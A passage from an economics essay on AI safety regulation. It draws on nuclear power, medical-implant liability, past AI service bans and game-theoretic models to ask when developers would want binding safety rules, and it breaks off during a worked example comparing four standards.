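*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the third chapter of Benson's *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* (2021) as quantitative evidence of a regulatory backlash to Three Mile Island. The thesis documents a dramatic increase in regulation, but dates its start to about 1970, nine years before the accident. In July 1971, a court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the regulator to carry out its own environmental reviews, and licensing stopped for 18 months while the regulator learned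 to comply. In Benson's later paper on the same subject, the average review of a construction permit took 14 months for permits issued before the ruling and 40 months for applications pending at the time. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months to 46.

Benson also counted the guides that the regulator's staff published to explain its requirements. New guides peaked at 36 in 1973, and revisions peaked at 30 in 1978. Both slowed in 1979, the year of the accident, perhaps because the accident took up the staff's time or because utilities had stopped proposing new plants. Reviews of operating licences stopped getting longer in the 1980s. If the accident had caused most of the increase in regulation, these measures should have risen after 1979.

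Much of the burden on American nuclear power looks more like the rule-triggered kind described earlier than like backlash. It grew without a major accident, out of a new environmental law, a court's reading of that law, and the public's loss of trust in the regulator.

The accident still had effects that Benson's counts of guides and months might not capture. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident led to increasingly strict safety standards between 1979 and 1985. A new standard is especially expensive for a half-built plant, because the builder pays for the original work, for tearing it out, and for doing it again. A worldwide study by Csereklyei and colleagues found that neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl, the 1986 disaster in the Soviet Union, had a statistically significant effect on construction times, but Benson (2022),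 in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, did find an effect.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the cost increase regulation caused. Cohen (1979) found that opponents who contested a licence could cause major delays, raising the cost of a plant by up to 10 percent, but could not force major design changes. Delays of that size explain only a small part of the cost difference between Yankee Rowe and Seabrook. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) points to design changes that the NRC ordered during construction in the 1970s and 1980s, but also to falling labour productivity. It attributes overruns in recent Western projects to the industry's habit of starting to build before finishing the design. High interest rates and weaker demand for electricity also led utilities to abandon plants in the 1980s.

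The nuclear industry's later record suggests that not all its problems came from regulation. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) says that safety standards rise after every major accident, which may make nuclear power too expensive to compete. But it also describes how a South Carolina utility abandoned two half-finished reactors in 2017 after reviewing their costs, and how Finland's nuclear regulator found thousands of mistakes in the construction of a reactor at Olkiluoto. Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan have built reactors much faster than Western countries, so high costs are not inevitable, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to lighter regulation and how much to better construction.

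Some of the regulation also seems to have made plants safer. Benson compared reactors of similar age and design and found that a 1 percent longer review of the operating licence was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents per month once the reactor was running. This does not prove that longer reviews prevented incidents, and the reported incidents were mostly minor. But it is a reason not to count all compliance costs as waste, since a rule that raises a product's price may also reduce the harm it does.

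The response to the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was much closer to a ban. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident. Germany, which had no accident, closed eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in 2023. It had already planned to give up nuclear power, so Fukushima hastened the ban but was not its only cause. Germany later agreed to pay its utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, so owners do not always bear the whole cost of a ban.

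These cases suggest that an AI developer could face a wide range of outcomes after a disaster. American utilities kept their existing plants and finished dozens more, but lost growth prospects that were already fading. Japanese utilities lost the use of plants they had already paid for. An AI company's value depends mainly on growth, so even the American outcome could cost its owners most of their stake.

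### When liability drives products off the market

Lawsuits can have the same effect as a ban if a supplier expects them to cost more than the product earns. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The FDA had cleared its product, and surgeons liked it until the implants began to break apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had the money to pay.

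Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same. In a survey from the early 1990s, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

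Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose the implant makers' willingness to pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost of l. If production costs nothing, the supplier earns the most by charging (1 + l)/2. Half of the implant makers buy at that price if l is zero, and a quarter buy if l is 0.5. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay more than the expected legal cost, so the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving if its other markets are much larger, as DuPont's were.

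The implant makers suffered more than the suppliers. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints, fell by 36 percent relative to other devices, while DuPont's patenting of polymers did not fall noticeably. American implant makers cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. That difference makes it less likely that patenting fell because patients had lost interest in implants. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any gain in safety.

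In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Liability had therefore kept useful products off the market for longer than many formal suspensions do, even though no court had found DuPont at fault.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells the same model to many industries, and some of its customers are startups that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. If the victims sued the developer, it might refuse to sell to the riskiest customers, such as makers of medical software, and lose only a small part of its revenue. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. A small company's limited liability would then also reduce the supply of useful products.

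When lawsuits target the makers of a product directly, the damage seems to be smaller. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm facing mass lawsuits over one type of device became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type during the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Its competitors also cut back, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, other types of device were unaffected, and the newer devices were safer. The implant case therefore looks extreme, since the suppliers' legal costs were far out of proportion to what they earned.

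Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that AI-specific liability rules, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, will discourage companies from using AI where it could do the most good and will favour large firms that can afford the lawyers. The claim about large firms fits the earlier example of the hospital model, where the rule drove out the smaller seller first. But Lyons offers no measurements, and the medical device evidence suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on who has to pay.

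### AI bans so far

Governments have already banned or suspended AI products several times, though never after a catastrophe:

| Place | What the government restricted | Start | Main reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ChatGPT | March 2023 | Privacy and lack of age checks | About 4 weeks |
| Indonesia | Grok | January 2026 | Sexual images of real people made without consent | About 3 weeks |
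| Malaysia | Grok | January 2026 | Same as Indonesia | About 2 weeks |
| Nevada and Illinois | AI therapy | Mid-2025 | Safety of patients | No end date |
| New York City and Los Angeles schools | Students' use of generative AI | September 2026 | Concerns about children's use of AI | Recent |

The first three were suspensions of a whole service that ended when the company made changes. Italy's authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training its models on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users produced sexual images of women and children with it. Both restored access after receiving assurances about new safeguards, and Indonesia said it could block Grok again if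 the problem returned.

These suspensions probably cost the companies little in lost sales. If Italy had accounted for 3 percent of OpenAI's expected profits, a four-week block would have destroyed about 0.02 percent of the company's continuation value by the earlier formula. The true share may have been lower. OpenAI objected that the €15 million fine the Italian authority imposed in December 2024 was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The changes themselves and the risk that other countries would follow probably hurt the companies more than the lost sales did. European privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT while the Italian block was still in place.

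The American bans have no fixed end, but they cover much less. Illinois forbids companies from offering AI therapy and limits how licensed therapists can use AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work, and people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. A startup that sells only an AI therapist can lose most of its value in a state with such a law, while OpenAI or Google loses only one of thousands of uses for its products.

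The school bans are narrower still. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, September 2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A company that sells AI tutoring to school districts could lose two of its largest potential customers. Developers of general models would lose some future users if children who do not learn to use AI at school are slower to adopt it.

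So far, AI bans have been either short or narrow, and no leading developer has lost a large part of its market to one. This is some evidence that regulators will allow a popular AI product back once its maker fixes the problem. But developers could fix the problems behind these bans within weeks, by adding an age check or blocking certain images. After a large cyberattack or an AI-assisted pandemic, there might be no known way to make the model safe, and regulators would have much less reason to allow it back quickly. Japan's long shutdown may be a better guide to that situation than Italy's short one.

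### A ban or a bailout

After a disaster, a government could also rescue the company responsible, for example by lending it money or giving it contracts that help it recover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the more a developer expects a backlash, the less it can expect a rescue. If a developer thinks a disaster would have a 70 percent chance of leading to a permanent ban on its products, it can put at most a 30 percent chance on a rescue that lets it keep selling them.

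Rescues and bans are only partly mutually exclusive, because a government can save a company and still ban what it sells. In 2012 Japan's government put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, and took control of the company, while its undamaged reactors stood idle. The rescue kept TEPCO operating so that it could compensate victims and supply electricity, but it did not restore the profits shareholders had expected, so a rescue of this kind does little to reduce owners' fear of an accident.

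Whether a developer should expect a ban or a rescue depends partly on how much the government needs it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that US administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security. A government that depends on a company's models would harm itself by banning them or letting the company fail. The developers with the most important models may therefore have less reason than others to fear a ban and more reason to hope for a rescue.

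## Why a firm might want rules that bind itself and its rivals

A developer that fears an accident can take more care without waiting for a law. If five weeks of testing would be best for its owners, it can test for five weeks. Why would it want a legislature to require that?

Suppose a developer's profit depended only on its own testing, and three weeks of testing earned it the most. A law requiring two weeks would change nothing, and a law requiring four would cost it money. Even a three-week law would bring inspections and paperwork, so the developer would do best with no law. It would want one only if the law did something its own testing cannot, such as making its rivals test more or changing what a court would order it to pay.

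### Shared reputation

Testing its own models does not protect a developer from a rival's accident, even though the accident could lead to a ban on both companies' products. Suppose an industry has n equal firms, and an accident at any of them would get all their products banned. Let L be the industry's total loss from the ban, so that each firm loses L/n, and let p(x) be the chance that a firm spending x on care causes the accident. Acting alone, a firm chooses x to minimize

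x + p(x) × L/n

because it has no control over the risk from the others. If a law set the same x for everyone, the total chance of a ban would be about n × p(x), and each firm would want the law to minimize

x + p(x) × L

Each firm therefore wants the law to require as much care as companies would take if each bore the whole industry's loss. Without the law, a firm considers only its own share of that loss.

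Consider an example with five firms, each with a continuation value of $80 billion, that leaves out damages to isolate the effect of the ban. As before, a firm that spends nothing on care has a 1 percent chance of an accident, and each $35 million it spends halves that chance.

| | Each firm decides alone | The law each firm would want |
|---|---|---|
| Care per firm | $140 million | $221 million |
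| Chance that a given firm causes an accident | 0.063% | 0.013% |
| Each firm's expected loss from a ban | $252 million | $50 million |
| Care plus expected loss, per firm | $392 million | $271 million |

The law would save each firm $121 million, but firms would probably not keep a promise to spend the same amount. A firm that went back to spending $140 million would save $81 million, while its own expected loss would rise by only $40 million. Its four rivals' expected losses would rise by a total of $162 million. A small startup would be more tempted to break the promise than a company that makes up most of the industry's value.

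The problem remains even when developers have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an article by Nick Bostrom and colleagues, points out that mistakes become more likely as more people can act independently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this argument to AI. If each of five well-meaning developers had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would release such a model.

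The public gains when firms want stricter rules for this reason, because fewer accidents mean fewer victims. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so the law they want may still be too weak. They may also find it cheaper to hide bad news than to prevent accidents. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

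### How nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear utilities largely kept to themselves before the accident at Three Mile Island. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the first detailed account of how this changed the industry. As the title suggests, each utility's future depended partly on how safely the others ran their plants.

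The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drillers. It found that a team of about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, inspected each site every two years, and that the whole process took five to six weeks. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 would be shut down.

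INPO also had some financial power. The utilities' mutual insurer charged less to cover plants with INPO's top grades, and it would probably have reconsidered covering any utility that left INPO, though none ever did.

INPO took years to gain this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel organized by INPO condemned the owner's restart plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

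At Peach Bottom, pressure from other utilities worked only after the regulator acted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the NRC's power to revoke licences as an important backstop and cites research arguing that a constant threat of tighter regulation keeps the system working. If the utilities had let a careless member ignore INPO, they would have risked stricter rules for everyone.

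The threat has varied in strength. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, pressure from Congress in the 1990s led the NRC to regulate the industry less strictly, and the NRC's fines fell markedly. The oil spill commission still judged INPO a success in 2011, so peer pressure and insurance may sustain such a system for some time once it exists. Emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer since the 1980s, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said in a presentation that self-regulation was neither perfect nor sufficient.

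AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded it, so they did not lose customers by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, guard their methods closely, and could violate antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they sell. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that sellers have less incentive to police themselves when there are more of them and when monitoring costs more. There are only a few leading AI developers, which helps, but it is difficult to check what each does before a release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, as the beginnings of an INPO with a very long way to go. A developer that wants its rivals to take more care therefore has more reason than a utility had to want a law.

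### Buyers' confidence

Careful developers can lose sales because customers can't tell them apart from careless ones. Suppose many developers sell diagnostic tools to hospitals, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. A tool of quality q costs q thousand dollars to supply and is worth 1.5 times as much to a hospital. Hospitals cannot judge quality before they buy, so they pay what an average tool is worth to them.

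If every tool were for sale, the average quality would be 50 and hospitals would pay $75,000. Developers whose tools cost more than that would stop selling. Average quality would then fall to 37.5, hospitals would pay about $56,000, and more developers would stop selling. In the end nobody would sell anything, even though every tool is worth more than it costs.

A good developer could not prevent this by improving its own tool, since hospitals would not notice. But if a law banned every tool with a quality below 33.3, the average quality of the rest would be 66.7. Hospitals would then pay $100,000, which is just enough to keep even the best developer in the market.

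Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that quality tends to deteriorate in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Minimum standards benefit society in some of these markets, but are likely to be too high if the industry sets them. The hospital example shows one way an industry could set too high a standard. A developer with a tool of quality 80 would earn $20,000 per sale if the minimum were 33.3. A minimum of 80 would be best for the developer, raising the price to $135,000 and its profit per sale to $55,000, but hospitals would lose many tools that were worth more than they cost.

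Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that these markets tend to deteriorate, but found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society. Certification, which labels the better products without banning the others, might do more good. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself accepted this.

Rules can also create information that buyers would not otherwise get. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, modelled a regulator that must approve a product before a firm can sell it. In the working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly how good the product is, but the firm knows more than the regulator. The firm can pay for up to two public tests before it applies for approval.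 The regulator demands a better product than the firm would need to profit from selling it.

Suppose the regulator requires an estimated success rate of at least 32 percent. A product that succeeded in 3 of 10 earlier trials falls short, but one more success would bring it to 4 out of 11, or 36 percent. A product that succeeded in 2 of 10 would need two more successes. Without the regulator, the firm would have sold either product immediately and saved the cost of the tests. But buyers are less uncertain about approved products, so they are more likely to try one and to switch to a better one, even if approval does little to improve quality.

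The model shows that sales can rise, but not that a firm would gain more from the extra sales than it spent on tests and lost to rejections. It includes only one firm at the approval stage and leaves out some of the costs of regulation.

Business leaders in American aviation saw safety rules as a way to win customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how they championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some mandatory certification. They believed that the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action" on safety.

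Brundage and colleagues see a similar problem in AI, where responsible developers spend more on safety but less cautious ones can make the same claims cheaply. They propose independent audits, which would help careful developers win contracts with governments and large companies.

Developers do not always need a law to prove their quality. Underwriters Laboratories has long tested and certified products for companies that choose to pay for it, and insurers have begun to cover small and medium-sized failures of AI products. Customers care mainly about their own risks, so a developer that wants rules only to reassure customers may want strict rules on reliability and weak rules on harm to outsiders.

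### Commitments between developers and the firms that adapt their models

Many AI products involve at least two companies, one that develops a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each gains when the other makes the product safer, and each would like the other to pay for the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyzed this relationship as a game.

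In the simplest version, the developer first raises the model's safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of b₀². The adapter then raises it to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and the revenue equals b₁. If the two firms split it equally, they earn:

- Developer: b₁/2 − b₀²
- Adapter: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

Without rules, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. This happens when each has added 0.25. The table compares that outcome with three possible laws, holding the equal split fixed:

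| Law | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

If the law requires only the adapter to bring the product's safety to 0.49, safety falls slightly from the 0.5 reached without a law. Without the law, the adapter adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so if the developer does less, the product is less safe and earns less. With the law, the developer can do nothing and leave the adapter to reach 0.49 alone. A requirement of 0.38 would have the same effect and would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A requirement above 0.5 could not reduce safety, because the product would have to be safer than it was before. Laufer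 and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the adapter alone reduces safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Requirements on both firms can double safety and raise both firms' earnings by a third. The firms could not rely on a promise to each other instead. If the developer raised safety to 0.5 as promised, the adapter would earn the most by adding only 0.25 rather than the agreed 0.5. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than without the agreement. Expecting this, the developer would not keep its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

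Both firms would be willing to pay for a law that solved this problem. But a contract could do the same if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it, so the firms need a law only if a regulator can check things that a court cannot.

When the two firms want such a law, the public benefits too, because the product becomes safer. But a final safety of 1 maximizes the firms' combined earnings, so they would want nothing stricter. This holds even if outsiders still face serious risks, because the model does not include harm to outsiders.

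The two firms' interests conflict in the last row of the table. If the split stays equal, the developer earns much more when the law makes the adapter responsible for reaching 1 than when it regulates both firms. A developer may therefore argue that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. An adapter that could renegotiate its share would recover some of its loss.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied one developer that sells to several competing firms and found that weak rules do not backfire. One likely reason is that the developer invests before it negotiates its fees, whereas the firms in the game above agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. If the developer neglects safety, its customers must spend more to fix the AI model, so they will pay it less.

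The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of what its customers gain from a safer model. A moderate minimum standard for the developer can then raise the industry's total profit, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The customers would want the moderate standard, but the developer would not, because it has already chosen the level of safety that earns it the most and a higher requirement would reduce its profit. Tsoy considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

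### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a rule that makes nobody safer, if the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) analyzed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. When a rival's costs rise, the rival produces less and the market price goes up. The firm gains if the higher price is worth more to it than its own cost of complying.

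The formula for competing firms' profits in Tsoy's model can show how this works. For two firms selling almost identical products, a firm's profit is proportional to

(1 − 2c + d)²

where c is its own cost per unit and d is its rival's. Suppose both costs start at 0.40, and a testing rule raises the firm's cost to 0.42 and the rival's to 0.48. The firm's profit rises by 14 percent and the rival's falls by 41 percent, while customers pay about 6 percent more. In this case, the firm gains whenever the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own.

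AI companies' costs of complying could easily differ this much. A rule requiring tests that a company already runs costs it almost nothing. A high fixed cost, like the $60 million a year in the earlier example of a model sold to hospitals, hurts small sellers most. If a law required developers to be able to shut off a model after release, a company that runs its model only on its own computers could comply easily, but one that lets anyone download its model might not be able to comply at all.

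This motive is a poor guide to what the public needs. It can lead a firm to support rules that are too strict, or expensive but useless. But it can have good results if the rules would cost careless rivals the most.

A firm's reaction to a cheaper way of complying can help reveal why it wants a rule. A firm that mainly fears that a rival's accident will harm the whole industry should welcome a shared testing service that lets small developers meet the standard at low cost, while one that wants to raise its rivals' costs should oppose it.

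### Heading off a worse rule

A firm may support a rule it dislikes to avoid one it dislikes more. Suppose a six-week testing rule would cost a developer $30 million, and a twelve-week rule would cost it $200 million. If Congress does nothing now, the developer sees a 50 percent chance of the twelve-week rule later, for an expected cost of $100 million. If passing the six-week rule would reduce that chance to 10 percent, the expected cost falls to $47 million. The developer should then support the six-week rule, even though it would oppose it if there were no threat of the twelve-week rule.

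In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) studied companies that cut pollution voluntarily to try to avoid regulation. In their model, citizens have to pay to organize and lobby for a law. Companies can cut pollution just enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile for the citizens. This can leave both sides better off, since neither has to pay for a political fight. They also found that US companies reduced toxic releases more where membership in conservation groups suggested a greater threat of regulation.

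Companies can do this without a law, but the free-rider problem returns if the threat depends on the whole industry's conduct. A company that keeps polluting still benefits if its rivals clean up enough to satisfy the public. The rivals may then want a mild law, or an industry body that can punish the polluter.

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that enforces rules against its members cheating customers. Because the body serves its members, it investigates them less often than customers would like. If the government threatens to investigate too, the body investigates more often, but only enough to keep the government out.

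Voluntary safety plans can fail without a credible threat of regulation, as an example from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill shows. After political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash from power generation, the US Environmental Protection Agency left electric utilities to rely on a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission also warned the oil industry not to put its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, in charge of policing safety, because the group had a record of opposing stronger safety rules.

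A milder rule that prevents a stricter one benefits the public only if it is better than what would probably have followed without it. If eight weeks of testing would be best for society, a six-week rule is clearly better than a long period with no rule. It might also be better than a twelve-week rule that kept useful models off the market. But if the alternative was a well-designed eight-week rule, the developer's support for six weeks would make the public worse off.

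### Protection from lawsuits

A developer may also want a rule it can point to in court. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. Some laws give more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims that the device should have been safer. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a similar lawsuit.

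The firm in the earlier example, which had $20 billion in assets and could cause $100 billion of harm, expected care and damages to cost it $120 million in total. It would therefore accept a legal requirement to spend up to $120 million on care if meeting the requirement protected it from all lawsuits over the accident. Spending the full $120 million would lower the chance of an accident from 0.25 percent to about 0.09 percent.

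But the firm would prefer to get the same protection more cheaply. If the law required only $10 million of care, the firm would have no reason to spend more, and the chance of an accident would rise to about 0.8 percent:

| | Lawsuits, no rule | Protection for spending $120 million | Protection for spending $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's total expected cost | $120 million | $120 million | $10 million |
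| Expected harm | $252 million | $93 million | $820 million |
| Care plus expected harm | $322 million | $213 million | $830 million |

A firm that wants protection can therefore want a rule without wanting a strict one. Its support for the rule is good for the public if lawmakers demand enough care in return, and very bad if they don't. A developer gains less from protection if it could not have paid the full damages, so lawmakers can demand less care in exchange.

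A weaker form of protection would avoid some of this danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could use an independent audit as evidence in court that it had acted with reasonable care. A judge could still find that the audit had missed an obvious risk, so the company would have some reason to do more than the auditors required.

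## Whether the risk of a ban offsets or compounds the effect of limited liability

Limited liability makes a firm want weaker safety rules than the public needs. Fear of a ban can make it want either weaker or stronger rules, and economists have mostly studied the two effects separately. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) comes closest to combining them. In its model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and finding out how harmful the product is. Once the product is on sale, a regulator that gives no weight to the firm's profit can ban the product or fine the firm up to its entire profit.

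This explains how much a firm will investigate, but not how strict a rule it would want. Adding a ban to the judgment-proof model gives a rough answer. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published finding.

### Damages and a ban after the same accident

Suppose a safety standard applies to every developer, so none can free-ride on the others, and treat the whole industry as one firm. An accident does harm H, and the firm is liable for a share λ of it. This share is below 1 if there are losses that victims can't prove or that the law doesn't compensate. As before, A is the firm's reachable assets and V is its continuation value.

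If regulators do not ban the product, the firm owes λH. It pays first from its assets, A, then by borrowing or selling shares against its future profits, V. The owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their loss is min(λH, A + V).

A permanent ban eliminates the future profits. The owners lose V, and the victims can collect only from the assets, so the owners' total loss is V + min(λH, A). If an accident leads to a ban with probability b, the owners' expected loss from an accident is

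(1 − b) × min(λH, A + V) + b × [V + min(λH, A)]

Suppose the firm has $20 billion in assets and future profits worth $80 billion (its continuation value), and an accident makes it liable for $60 billion. Without a ban, it pays $20 billion from its assets and $40 billion from its future profits. With a ban, it loses its $20 billion in assets and all $80 billion of its future profits. The ban costs the owners an extra $40 billion, because the other $40 billion of future profits would have gone to the victims anyway.

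Let T be the damages that the firm would have paid out of future profits:

T = min(λH, A + V) − min(λH, A)

In the example, T is $40 billion. The risk of a ban adds b × (V − T) to what the owners expect to lose in an accident.

The expected loss to society is

H + b × (V + C − R)

where C is the consumer surplus that users lose and R is the future harm that the ban prevents. Damages do not appear because they only move money from the owners to the victims.

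### What the fear of a ban adds

If damages alone would wipe out the owners' entire stake in the company, a ban gives them no further reason to want strict rules, because they have nothing more to lose. In the example, this happens once the firm's liability reaches $100 billion, at which point T equals V.

Figueroa and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm will investigate harm only if the fine would leave it some profit. In their model, the regulator bans a product that is likely to be very harmful unless someone shows how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by producing that evidence, but it has no reason to if the fine would then take all its profit.

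If damages would leave the owners with something, the risk of a ban gives them more to lose, so they will want a standard at least as strict as they would without that risk. The effect is strongest when the firm's assets could cover all the damages, because T is then zero and a ban, if certain, adds the full continuation value to the owners' loss. This risk therefore offsets the effect of limited liability, and it can overcorrect. Figueroa and colleagues found that a firm could spend more on investigating harm than was best for society if that was the only way to keep its product on the market.

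The threat of a ban can also change when a firm releases a product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares damages with forced withdrawal, setting each so that a bad product would leave the market at the same point. Damages reduce the firm's profit more, so it has less reason to pay for tests that might show the product to be good. Under the threat of withdrawal, the firm has a reason to wait for better evidence before launching, because a product launched on better evidence will probably stay on sale longer. If tests are cheap enough, the firm launches later than it would under damages. But these tests only reveal how good a product is, whereas a safety standard can also make it safer.

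### Measuring the gap against each benchmark

If a ban would do more harm than good, regulators would not impose it in the first best, so society's loss from an accident is just H. Fear of a ban raises the firm's preferred standard towards the first best, and past it if the owners would lose more than H from an accident. This can happen when a fairly small accident would lead regulators to ban a very profitable product.

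The constrained optimum, which takes regulators' tendency to ban too readily as given, also rises, because an accident now costs the public a useful product. Without a ban, the firm ignores H − min(λH, A + V) of the loss from an accident. The risk of a ban changes the ignored loss by

b × (C + T − R)

Under a ban, users lose C, the accident's victims lose T in damages, and the people whom the product would have harmed later gain R. The ignored loss shrinks only if R is greater than C + T, that is, if the ban leaves everyone except the firm's owners better off as a group.

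A ban benefits society only if R is greater than C + V. Since T is never greater than V, every ban that benefits society also shrinks the loss that the firm ignores, but some bans that don't benefit society shrink it too. Suppose a ban would cost users $200 billion, the owners $80 billion and the victims nothing. If it prevented $240 billion of harm, it would cost society $40 billion more than it saved, but it would still shrink that loss. A regulator that ignored profits would favour this ban.

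The gap between the standards that the firm and society want can shrink even when the loss that the firm ignores grows. Suppose an accident would cost society $500 billion and the firm $10 billion, and a ban that is certain to follow would raise these losses to $780 billion and $90 billion. The ignored loss grows from $490 billion to $690 billion, but the ratio of society's loss to the firm's falls from 50 to about 9. If every $35 million of care halves the chance of an accident, as in the earlier examples, the gap between society's best level of care and the firm's falls from about $198 million to $109 million.

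This happens because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. The firm had been skipping even cheap precautions, and the fear of a ban makes those worth taking. With this kind of care, the gap narrows whenever the ban raises the firm's loss proportionally more than society's.

An unjustified ban can therefore have a useful side effect. Figueroa and colleagues calculated the best policy for a planner who must work with an overcautious regulator. When the expected harm was moderate, the best policy was not to try to make the firm investigate. When it was high, the best policy was to tolerate some unjustified bans, because the fear of them made the firm investigate.

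### A worked example

Suppose lawmakers can choose between four standards:

| Standard | Cost of complying | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% |
| Light | $1 billion | 6% |
| Medium | $3 billion | 3% |
| Strict | $8 billion | 1% |

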